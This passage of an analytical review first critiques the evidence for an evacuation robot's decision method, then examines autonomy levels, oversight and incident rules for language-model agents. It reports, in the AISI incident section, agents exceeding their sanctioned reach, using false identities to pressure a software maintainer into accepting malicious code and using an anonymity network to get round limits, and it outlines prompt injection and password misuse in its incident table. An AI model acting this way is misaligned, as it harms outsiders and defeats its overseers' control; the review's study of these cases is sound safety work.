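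The last row assumes that the robot must pick one action. The formula also allows a strategy to choose at random, and at 40% the optimal strategy is to ask the survivor about 71% of the time, which gives an average success rate of exactly 90%. But Lestingi and colleagues have the robot take whichever action the strategy makes most probable. In this example, the robot would ask the survivor every time and succeed only 88% of the time. Engineers could prevent this by checking the action the robot will take as well as the strategy.

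### Four thousand simulated evacuations

Lestingi and colleagues tested the method in IMPACT+, a simulator of people leaving a transport hub. They did 4,000 runs in two sets, one with 150 to 700 evacuees and 1 to 30 first responders, and the other with 800 evacuees and 9 responders. They compared the method with having no robot, a robot that always calls a responder, a robot that always asks a survivor, and IDEA, the earlier system by Gavidia-Calderon and colleagues. IDEA uses the same kind of predictor but uses game theory to choose the robot's best response to what a survivor would rationally do. It does not require a minimum probability of safety.

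The table shows the size of FormIDEAble's advantage, based on how often a randomly chosen run with one method beats a run with the other.

| Compared with | Evacuation time, varied numbers | Evacuation time, 800 evacuees | Responder calls, varied numbers | Responder calls, 800 evacuees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | Small | Large | | |
| Always calling a responder | None detected | None detected | Negligible | Medium |
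| Always asking a survivor | Negligible | Medium | | |
| IDEA | Negligible | Small | Negligible | Medium |

The negligible differences are still statistically significant, because so many runs can reveal differences too small to matter. The main benefit came when responders were scarce. Evacuation then took about as long as with a robot that always called a responder, but required moderately fewer calls.

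The earlier results for IDEA are a reason for caution about the simulator. The headline result was a 13.6% cut in median evacuation time, from 308 seconds without a robot to 266 with one. That was for one of 20 settings for how long a fallen person takes to recover, and across all 20 the cut ranged from about 1% to 15%. Without a robot, the median was 309 seconds when recovery took 30 seconds and 310 seconds when it took ten minutes, so total evacuation time seems a poor measure of what happens to people who fall.

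The researchers also assumed some of the robot's benefit. In the IDEA experiments, they set a survivor's help to shorten the victim's recovery by 2% per time step without the robot's support and by 22% with it, reasoning that a robot could carry equipment such as oxygen. Other researchers had validated the original simulator, IMPACT, against evacuation drills, but before it included a rescue robot.

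A separate test used the formal model alone, with one survivor and two victims, one of them a child. When the goal was only to complete the task, the strategy saved time but did not consistently improve the child's chance of rescue. When the researchers added the child's priority to the goal, that chance rose substantially and the task took slightly longer. As with the care robot's rules, the software protects only the priorities that people specify.

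### What the guarantee covers

Lestingi and colleagues state that the robot's decisions meet the safety requirements under the model's assumptions, which include *q*. In the invented example, if the predictor gives 70% and the true figure is 30%, the software calculates that asking first works 94% of the time, but it actually works 86% of the time. They leave the effect of predictor errors on the guarantee to future work.

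The researchers did check how well the model predicted whether help would arrive in time in the simulator. Precision, the share of predicted successes that were real, was at least 93%. Recall, the share of real successes that the model predicted, was at least 94%. These figures are hard to interpret because the paper does not report how often help arrived in time overall. If help arrived in time in 93% of cases, a program that always predicted success would have 93% precision and 100% recall. With the looser of the two time limits, the model's recall was also 100%. Neither measure shows how often the model predicted failure when help was going to be late, which an assessor would want to know.

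The researchers trained the predictor on 100 runs of the IMPACT+ simulator and then tested it in the same simulator, without real evacuees. The paper calls IMPACT+ independently developed. This is true in the sense that it wasn't built from the formal model, but five of the paper's eight authors had created it by extending IMPACT.

Lestingi and colleagues give no accuracy figure for their predictor. The predictor in the IDEA experiments had a Brier score of 0.25. This score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability that a survivor would help and the outcome, counted as 1 if the survivor helped and 0 if not, so lower is better. A predictor that always answered 50% would also score 0.25. The IDEA predictor may still have learned something, because chance affects whether a survivor helps, and even a correct forecast of 40% has an expected score of 0.24. But the score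 is not evidence that it could distinguish likely helpers from unlikely ones. In the invented example, a predictor that always answered 50% would make the robot ask a survivor every time.

An earlier predictor based on speech did better, with a score of 0.12. But it learned from videos of survivors' accounts, and people may speak differently during an evacuation.

### People who followed a faulty robot

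Experiments with real people suggest that their response to a robot depends heavily on factors this predictor leaves out. In the best-known experiment, described in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot controlled by a hidden researcher guided each participant to a meeting room, supposedly to fill in a survey and read an article. It guided half of the 26 participants badly, for example by going to the wrong room first. Then an alarm sounded, artificial smoke appeared, and the robot directed people away from the marked exit.

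All 26 people followed the robot, including the 13 who had just seen it make mistakes. For those 13, the calculation used for the post drone's test flights gives a following rate of at least about 79%, with 95% confidence. The researchers also ran small follow-up tests in which, for example, the robot seemed broken or pointed to a dark room. Across all the tests, Robinette counted 37 of 42 people who followed the robot, two who waited with it and three who used the marked exit, according to Research & Development World.

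This surprised the researchers because, the Georgia Tech Research Institute reports, people in earlier simulations had not trusted a robot that made mistakes. The institute says the robot may have become an "authority figure" under the pressure of an emergency. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that people in danger may also shift responsibility onto the robot. Another possibility is that the participants trusted the experimenters. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) points out that it is hard to make a fake emergency convincing when people know they are in an experiment.

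Later work by some of the same researchers found much less obedience. Nayyar and Wagner (2020), in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, tested 480 people online in a simulated office. Participants had 40 seconds to find an exit. The robot either led them all the way or stood still and pointed them towards another robot. For some participants, the first robot had earlier gone in a figure of eight on the way to a meeting room, and some saw a crowd run the other way.

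| Robot's method | Earlier mistake? | Followed, no crowd | Followed, crowd running the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads the way | No | 75% | 45% |
| Leads the way | Yes | 60% | 12% |
| Points to the next robot | No | 27% | 2% |
| Points to the next robot | Yes | 19% | 3% |

*Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) reports another simulation, in which explanations from the robot made people more likely to follow it when the crowd went elsewhere.

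People watching a countdown on a screen at home are in no danger, which may explain why a mistake affected them more than it affected people in a smoky corridor. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) reports "mixed results" from physical experiments meant to confirm or refute his laboratory's simulations. Wagner argues that real-world experiments should support any simulation in this field, but none yet support FormIDEAble.

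*Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) describes a physical experiment with nearly 70 people and an unannounced smoke alarm. In *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) used video of 14 people to build models that predict where an evacuee will move next. A predictor for FormIDEAble would need similar data on whether people stop to help.

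### Predicting help from age, gender and culture

Following a robot to an exit is different from staying in danger to help a stranger, so neither 75% nor 12% should be used as the value of *q* in FormIDEAble's model. But the share of Nayyar and Wagner's participants who followed the robot ranged from 2% to 75%, even though they all came from the same online pool. Most of that range must come from the situation, but the predictor's inputs describe only the two people. The IDEA version also learned from runs without a robot, so it had no examples of people responding to a robot's request.

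A further hazard is that a survivor who overtrusts the robot may agree too readily to help. If the robot has misjudged where the fire is, it could send the helper into the fire, and the rescue would still meet a goal that covers only the fallen person. In the game that Gavidia-Calderon and colleagues use to explain IDEA, anyone who follows the robot has a 100% chance of getting out, compared with 80% for a survivor who leaves alone. This assumes that the robot never leads anyone the wrong way. A safety case would need a separate goal for the helper's safety. This goal is more important if evacuation robots behave with authority so that people obey them, as Wagner wants.

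The demographic inputs are the weakest part of the design. Age, gender and culture affect helping in IMPACT+ because its designers built in those effects, which may be different in a real fire. According to social identity theory, shared danger should override such differences, which is another reason for doubt. The robot would also have to guess a stranger's culture, perhaps from their face, clothes or accent.

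The ethical problem would remain even if the predictions were more accurate. The robot would more often ask people from groups with a high predicted *q* to stay in a dangerous place, and it could help two people with the same injury differently because of their age or background. One of the ethical questions Wagner lists for these robots is the need to avoid favouring some evacuees over others.

Engineers could leave out the demographic inputs and plan for a range of values instead. If trials showed only that between 30% and 70% of people agree to help, the robot in the invented example should call a responder, because asking the survivor first might succeed only 86% of the time. Engineers could narrow the range by running realistic drills in which a robot asks for help, including after it has made a mistake and while a crowd is leaving. The robot could also call a responder and ask the survivor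 at the same time, then cancel the call if the survivor agrees. With these numbers, that would meet the 90% target for any value of *q*, though some calls would be cancelled.

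## Defining and assuring the autonomy of language-model agents

Unlike the evacuation robot, which chooses between asking a survivor and calling a first responder, a language-model agent has no short list of possible actions. Its large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, chooses and carries out actions over several steps using tools such as a search engine, a file system or an email account. One company may require its agent to request approval before every action, while another lets the same agent run unsupervised overnight.

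### One request at five levels

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. (This is a different Feng from the one whose team checked the care robot's rules.) The paper names its five levels after the user's role and illustrates each with the same request, in which the user wants help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

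| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests search terms, summarises reports the user picks, and completes the user's code | Decides every step |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then reads reports while the user analyses data | Edits the plan and the agent's work, and can take over |
| 3 | Consultant | Does the research, but asks which topics to explore and whether its references are reliable | Comments, pauses the agent and requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
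| 4 | Approver | Chooses the sources, data and format, and stops only for things like a password or a confirmation | Supplies what is missing, and approves or rejects |
| 5 | Observer | Delivers a finished report with its own analysis and charts | Reads the activity log or shuts the agent down |

Levels 3 and 4 can look alike, since both agents may ask about the format of the report. The level 3 agent asks what the user needs from the report, while the level 4 agent has already chosen bullet points and asks the user to confirm. A user who needs a table of job losses by industry is more likely to say so when asked the level 3 agent's question.

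Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability, because the model, the tools and the computer are the same at all five levels. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while one that can only do arithmetic is highly autonomous if it runs in the background all day without supervision. They think level 1 suits high-stakes work that needs expertise, and level 4 suits tasks with many small decisions where a mistake does little harm.

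In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) instead require an autonomous agent to be the main place where decisions happen. Software that trades shares by fixed rules fails this requirement, because its programmers made the decisions in advance. The same software is highly autonomous under Feng and colleagues' definition if nobody is involved while it trades. That definition is easier to check, because an assessor can find out whether a program asks anyone before it buys.

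Like the post drone's operator, an approver who accepts everything unread isn't really controlling the agent. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open questions for level 4.

### What the agent can reach

An agent that only reads web pages can do less damage unsupervised than one that makes payments. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) therefore adds a second scale called agency, by which they mean what a system can perceive and affect, rather than the capacity to act towards an end.

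| Agency level | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Reason and write using only the material it receives |
| 2 | Use safe local tools, such as a program that checks a form for missing fields |
| 3 | Read outside sources, such as a database of court cases |
| 4 | Make outside changes that are cheap to undo, such as a draft record |
| 5 | Make outside changes that are costly to undo, such as a payment or an official filing |

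Suppose a town's permit office uses an agent to decide applications for house extensions. The agent reads each application, checks it against the planning rules and enters the decision in the official register. A supervisor watches but does not sign anything off. On this grid, the agent is at level 5 for both agency and autonomy.

The office then introduces what Safin and Balta call write staging. The assistant enters each decision as pending, and the official register doesn't change until someone or something makes the entry final. This lowers the assistant's agency from 5 to 4, because the office can easily delete a pending entry. Its autonomy stays at 5, since it still works through the applications without asking anyone.

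If an official reads each pending entry before it becomes final, the office has added a checkpoint, a fixed pause for human review, and autonomy at that step drops to 4. If the official clicks "finalise all" on 200 entries every Friday, the office has added little more than a delay. An entry may also be harder to undo in practice than in the database, because a homeowner who sees "approved, pending" might sign a contract with a builder that afternoon.

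Write staging is one of six tactics that Safin and Balta describe for moving a system around the grid. Besides checkpoints, two others affect autonomy:

- Escalation, in which the agent stops when it judges that it should not continue, for example because its confidence is low.
- Delegation, in which a second agent takes over a task that a person used to do.

The remaining two affect agency. The office can add or remove tools, or it can "fence" a tool so that it accepts only certain targets or values. A fenced register tool might reject any entry for a listed building. This control is stronger and easier to verify than telling the model to leave listed buildings alone, because it doesn't depend on the model following instructions. Escalation is weaker because an assistant that confidently misreads a plan won't stop to escalate.

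Safin and Balta applied the tactics to a system that sorts a public organisation's incoming documents and emails them to the right department. As the system's accuracy improved, the designers replaced an approval step with escalation for low-confidence items. The paper gives no error rates before or after the change, so it shows how to use the grid but not whether escalation was as safe as approval.

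The two scales also differ somewhat at the top. Feng and colleagues' level 5 leaves the user only an emergency off-switch, while Safin and Balta's lets a person intervene. A buyer who reads "autonomy level 5" in a contract should ask which scale the seller used.

### Four dimensions and a legal threshold

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, a 2025 paper by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, goes further and describes agents by autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy is how much an agent can affect its surroundings, so it overlaps with Safin and Balta's agency. Goal complexity and generality separate agents that the grid would put in the same square. The permit assistant and a general office assistant could both write pending records unsupervised, but the general assistant could also plan a conference, so its assessors would have to test far more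 kinds of task.

The European Union's AI Act uses autonomy mainly to decide what counts as AI. It defines an AI system partly as one that is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and infers from inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition exclude systems that work only with full manual human involvement. Under the guidelines, a system that produces an output by itself is independent enough, even if a person typed in the input.

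This threshold is low: an agent at Feng and colleagues' level 1 would normally pass it, and the permit assistant passes it both before and after write staging. The Act doesn't define the "varying levels" or say how to measure them. But it requires human oversight of high-risk systems to be proportionate to their risks, autonomy and context of use, so providers of these systems still need some way to describe their autonomy. The five user roles could help if the description also covers what the system can change.

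### How much autonomy people grant

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, examines how people supervise the company's model, Claude, using two kinds of data from late 2025 and early 2026. The first comes from Claude Code, the company's programming agent, where researchers could follow whole sessions. The second is a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command) by agents that customers had built on Claude. The researchers could not link these calls into sessions.

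| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Time Claude Code works before it stops | Median of about 45 seconds |
| The same, for the longest 0.1% of turns | At least 25 minutes or slightly less in autumn 2025, and over 45 minutes by January 2026 |
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | About 20% for new users, over 40% for users with 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% for users with about 10 sessions, about 9% for experienced users |
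| Customers' tool calls that appear to have a person involved | 73% |
| Customers' tool calls that appear irreversible | 0.8% |

Experienced users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic interprets this as active monitoring, in which people let the agent work and step in when necessary. That is plausible, but the figures would look similar if experienced users were no more watchful and just had more actions to interrupt. A new user can stop a bad action by refusing to approve it, which doesn't count as an interruption.

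Users interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. The published categories don't show how often someone prevented a harmful action or failed to prevent one.

Claude also stops on its own, and it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It most often stopped to offer a choice of approaches (35% of stops), and 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation. These pauses are useful only if they come at the right moments, and Anthropic says it can't confirm that they do.

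Only 0.8% of the sampled actions were irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions. The share also depends on what counts as irreversible. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, whereas Safin and Balta treated their system's emails as reversible because the staff who received them could correct a mistake.

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. In the terms used earlier for the post drone, Claude had a lot of executive autonomy and much less goal autonomy. This gives an assessor only limited reassurance, because execution decisions can also do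 damage, for example by deleting the wrong folder.

That study also found that one instruction from a novice led to about five actions, compared with about 12 for an expert. The same product therefore works with different amounts of independence for different users, even if its designers gave everyone the same controls.

### The limits of a developer's own data

Claude did much of the classifying in both studies, including rating the risk and autonomy of its own actions. Anthropic checked some results against other records, but its privacy rules prevented staff from reading the underlying conversations. The company also couldn't see what happened outside its systems. A human might later have reviewed the work of an agent that appeared to work alone, and an apparent share trade or data theft might have been a test.

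The sample counts actions, so an agent that edits a file 300 times has much more weight than one that makes a single payment. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls. The data covers one company's models, and that company has a commercial interest in showing that people use them safely. Its figures on actual use are the most detailed in this section, but outsiders can't check them without access to the records.

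These measurements also differ from tests of how long a task a model can complete. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. In Claude Code, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted about 42 minutes or more. The five-hour figure measures difficulty by how long a person would take, while the 42 minutes is how long Claude ran. A model could finish a five-hour task in 20 minutes, or spend two hours failing at a one-hour task.

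Anthropic acknowledges that the two are not directly comparable, but concludes that people give models less latitude than the models can handle. A 50% success rate only weakly supports this conclusion, since a permit office, for example, would not let an assistant work alone on difficult applications if it got half of them wrong.

Usage records also can't show whether a person who clicked "approve" had read anything. Field studies can come closer. In the 2025 paper *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Ruanqianqian Huang and colleagues observed 13 experienced developers using programming agents and surveyed 99. The developers valued the agents' speed but kept control of the software's design, and used their expertise to direct and check the agents' work. They were able to judge the code, and an official who approves pending permits all day may behave differently. The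 study was also not designed to count the errors the developers missed.

### Agents that went beyond their task

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

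In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and found no evidence that it caused real-world harm.

AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse to measure the most the models could do. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But some agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people or use the internet against them, because such an instruction hadn't seemed necessary. AISI is also unsure how far the agents understood that they were dealing with the real world.

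Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* rightly warns against treating 10 in 122, or about 8%, as a failure rate for products on sale. The runs were also not independent of each other, because one agent left public messages for others, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. The confidence calculation used for the post drone's test flights would therefore be misleading here.

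The tests complicate the claim that a designer sets an agent's level of autonomy. AISI chose to let the agents work alone over many steps, and it describes no approval step that they bypassed. But it had not properly chosen how far they could reach. The internet access it provided for downloading tools also let them contact strangers. In Safin and Balta's terms, the agents had the autonomy AISI designed but more agency than it intended.

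Restrictions did not always hold, however. One agent used an anonymity network to get round some of a website's limits. A designer's limit on an agent's autonomy works only as far as something enforces it. If the permit office only tells its assistant to leave entries pending, it is relying on the assistant's behaviour. It could instead deny the assistant's account permission to make entries final, and so rely on access controls that it can test separately from the assistant.

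The attempted deception also matters for the use of human approval as a safeguard. The agent tried to manipulate the maintainer's decision about whether to accept code, and the maintainer's role was much like that of a level 4 agent's user. Feng and colleagues had asked how misaligned agents, whose aims conflict with their users', might persuade inattentive users to approve risky actions. AISI's case did not involve an agent deceiving its own user, but it makes the question less hypothetical.

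### What counts as a control incident

On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for responding to incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents. The practices use the term "super intelligence" (SI) because a recent executive order told federal agencies to use it instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The term does not mean that an agent is more intelligent than people.

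National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* quotes the new definition of an "SI control incident", which occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise an operator's policies, controls or security measures. These can be explicit or implicit, but they must be intended to define the task's scope or ensure human oversight. A near miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

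Here is how the definition might apply to the permit assistant.

| Event | Control incident? |
|---|---|
| It finds an administrator's password and uses it to make its own entries final | Yes |
| It starts searching for such a password, and a monitor stops it | Probably a near miss |
| An applicant hides an instruction to approve in a document, and the assistant obeys | No, because an adversary instructed it |
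| It misreads a drawing and approves an extension that is too tall | No, because it made a mistake within its task |

The word "implicit" makes the definition fit AISI's tests, where nobody had written down a rule against deceiving strangers. It also leaves room for argument, because an operator may discover only afterwards that it had an implicit policy. Under the definition, investigators need to establish what the agent did, what it had been told and which limit it crossed, but not that it had a goal or intended to break a rule.

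In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga criticises the definition in the third row for excluding agents that follow hidden hostile instructions. He also objects that the practices mainly address organisations that train or test agents, when about half of the disclosed incidents reached an outside party. By his account, four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised action between July and October 2026. His company sells security services, but the criticism is sound for the permit office, because a homeowner's neighbour loses the same amount of daylight whether the assistant was deceived, mistaken or acting on its own. Separate categories help investigators find causes, but a safety case has to cover every category.

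### Certificates for autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates". A certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, instructions, tools and environment. To get one, a developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", which has the same form as a safety case but is meant to show that the agent will not exceed the stated level. The body would then run private tests. A developer who later added a tool or changed the environment would have to renew the certificate.

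An autonomy case could support a safety case. For example, a hospital might argue that an agent is safe to use because it always consults a doctor before changing a prescription. But a certificate alone would not show that an agent is safe, since even a level 1 agent can give its operator bad advice.

The proposed test for assigning a level is called an assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it doesn't reach the required score, a standby user gives approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until it does. If the required score is 80%, an agent that scores 60% alone, 70% with approvals and 85% with advice would be at level 3.

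If the developer then installs a better model that scores 82% alone, the agent moves to level 5, even if the rules about when it should consult its user haven't changed. The test result therefore depends on capability, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep separate from autonomy. The test measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, but a certificate for a maximum level requires evidence about whether the agent ever goes ahead without the help or permission it is supposed to seek.

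Testing alone may not provide that evidence, because a few dozen clean runs can't rule out rare violations, as with the post drone's test flights. Checking that the agent's tools refuse unapproved actions would be more convincing, because the evaluator can test the barrier as well as the agent's behaviour. Even then, the agent might find a route the evaluator didn't know about, as AISI's agents did.

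Feng and colleagues suggest that AISI or METR could issue certificates, but they report no trial of the scheme. The first practical difficulty may be renewal, because developers frequently change an agent's model and tools, and the existing certificate would not cover the changed agent.

### Safety cases before training

Agents can act while a company is still training or testing them, so a safety case written just before release may come too late. In a safety case for a training run, the developer would have to explain, before the run starts, why the agent can't cause serious harm during it. The developer doesn't yet know what the trained model will be able to do, so the argument has to rely mainly on containment, monitoring and the ability to stop the run. Engineers might show that every network connection passes through a gateway that blocks unapproved destinations, and replay known incidents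 to see whether the alarms go off.

The October practices include parts of this. As National Law Review summarises them, organisations should:

- assess the risks before a training run, an evaluation or a deployment, and start only when their leadership is satisfied;
- expect agents to find misconfigurations and weaknesses frequently;
- keep agents away from the monitors and logs, and test whether an agent's output could attack a monitor;
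- verify after an incident that the strengthened controls would have caught it, before they restart.

A risk assessment is weaker than a safety case if nobody outside the project has to examine its reasoning. One assessment can also cover several runs, which saves work, but between runs an agent may gain abilities that the assessment did not consider. AISI made a similar mistake. It had judged internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

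Developers have published similar arguments for finished models. In 2025, Anthropic released a pilot report on the risk that its deployed models would sabotage people's work, and METR reviewed it. This is a useful precedent for outside review, but the review came after training. As of December 2026, the US practices for assessing risk before a training run are voluntary.

### Outside evaluators and government frameworks

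An outside evaluator can check a developer's claims without relying on the developer's own tests. For an agent, the evaluator needs the version that people will use, its tools and permissions, and logs that the agent can't alter. Testing a model with its safeguards switched off, as AISI did, helps reveal what it can do but doesn't show how well those safeguards work.

Evaluators also need assurance, so a safety case for testing has to include them within the system boundary. AISI found its incident through general security monitoring, because it had no monitor designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. It has since announced tighter network controls, live monitoring and extra checks that each task has a legitimate solution. It also said it intended METR to review the incident independently, though the scope was still under discussion when it published its report. TechRadar describes a similar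 problem at Anthropic, where a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left test machines connected to the internet while the models were told they were in an offline simulation.

Governments have also published general guidance for organisations that use agents. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released a voluntary framework advising organisations to limit an agent's tools and access in advance, make named people accountable, require approval at significant points, and test and monitor the agent. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom gave similar advice that spring, including to introduce agents in small steps.

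| Proposal | Evidence it needs | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy certificate | Proof that the agent stays within its level, and repeated tests after changes | Proposed in 2025, without a reported trial |
| Safety case before training | Tests of containment, monitoring and shutdown, and a review of the argument | US practices recommend a risk assessment, but do not require a safety case |
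| Outside evaluation | Access to the real configuration and to protected logs | AISI tests models, and the US practices recommend independent auditors |
| Singapore's framework | Permission records, named responsibilities, and checks that human approval works | Published, voluntary |

For the permit office, Singapore's framework is the most immediately usable of the four. The office can list its assistant's permissions this week, but it can't inspect how a foreign company trained the model. It could also test its approval step by adding wrong decisions to the pending entries and counting how many the officials catch.

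### Whether to build fully autonomous agents

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argued against the highest level of autonomy. They argued mainly that the risks to people grow as people give up more control to a system. An error can lead to further errors before anyone notices, and a system with more access can do more damage with each one. They prefer semi-autonomous agents, which, in Safin and Balta's summary, balance risks and benefits better because people keep meaningful oversight.

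In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) also argue against fully autonomous AI, giving 12 arguments that include bias, deception and a threat to human existence. By "fully autonomous" they mean a system that can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. They do not oppose autonomous AI in general.

At Feng and colleagues' level 5, the observer still gives the agent its goal, a report on the economy, and can still switch it off. The agent doesn't choose its own objectives, so someone could support a ban on machines that do and see no problem with this research agent. Mitchell and colleagues use a third test, in which the top level is a system that creates and runs new code, something an agent could do to draw a chart. A ban on the highest level of autonomy would therefore cover very different products depending on whose definition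 lawmakers chose.

One reply to Mitchell and colleagues is that human involvement can make the result worse. Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but they allow exceptions when the information is too complex for people to understand, so that they may introduce errors, and when the agent is in a closed environment and can't affect anything outside it. The second exception needs strong evidence that the environment is closed, since a connection opened for downloads can make it much less closed than it looks.

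Others have defended full autonomy for particular purposes. Adewumi and colleagues cite Riesen's moral case for autonomous weapons that reliably obey the laws of war, but object that Riesen does not explain whose laws the weapons should follow or how anyone would validate their reliability. An advocate could in principle answer this objection by supplying the missing evidence, but that would not resolve Adewumi and colleagues' worry about machines that choose their own goals.

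A stronger reply is that autonomy is only part of the risk. Safin and Balta describe a workable system with high autonomy that scans new laws, writes summaries and posts them on an internal page, but cannot change official records. It is probably less dangerous than an agent that makes payments with a tired clerk's approval. But this doesn't refute Mitchell and colleagues' claim when the systems being compared have the same reach. If the clerk catches even a few wrong payments and rarely blocks a correct one, removing the clerk makes the payment system worse.

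How much the clerk contributes therefore has to be tested. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that needs only a simple approval to earn money by itself poses similar risks to one that needs none. The software maintainer in AISI's tests shows how much a careful person can contribute, but that person was outside the experiment, knew the project well and had reason to be suspicious of strangers. The permit office's officials would be reviewing a familiar assistant that is usually right. If they catch most of the planted errors, the office has a good reason to keep them in charge of final decisions. If they miss most of them, it should restrict what the assistant can approve, because requiring their approval would do little to make the permits safer.
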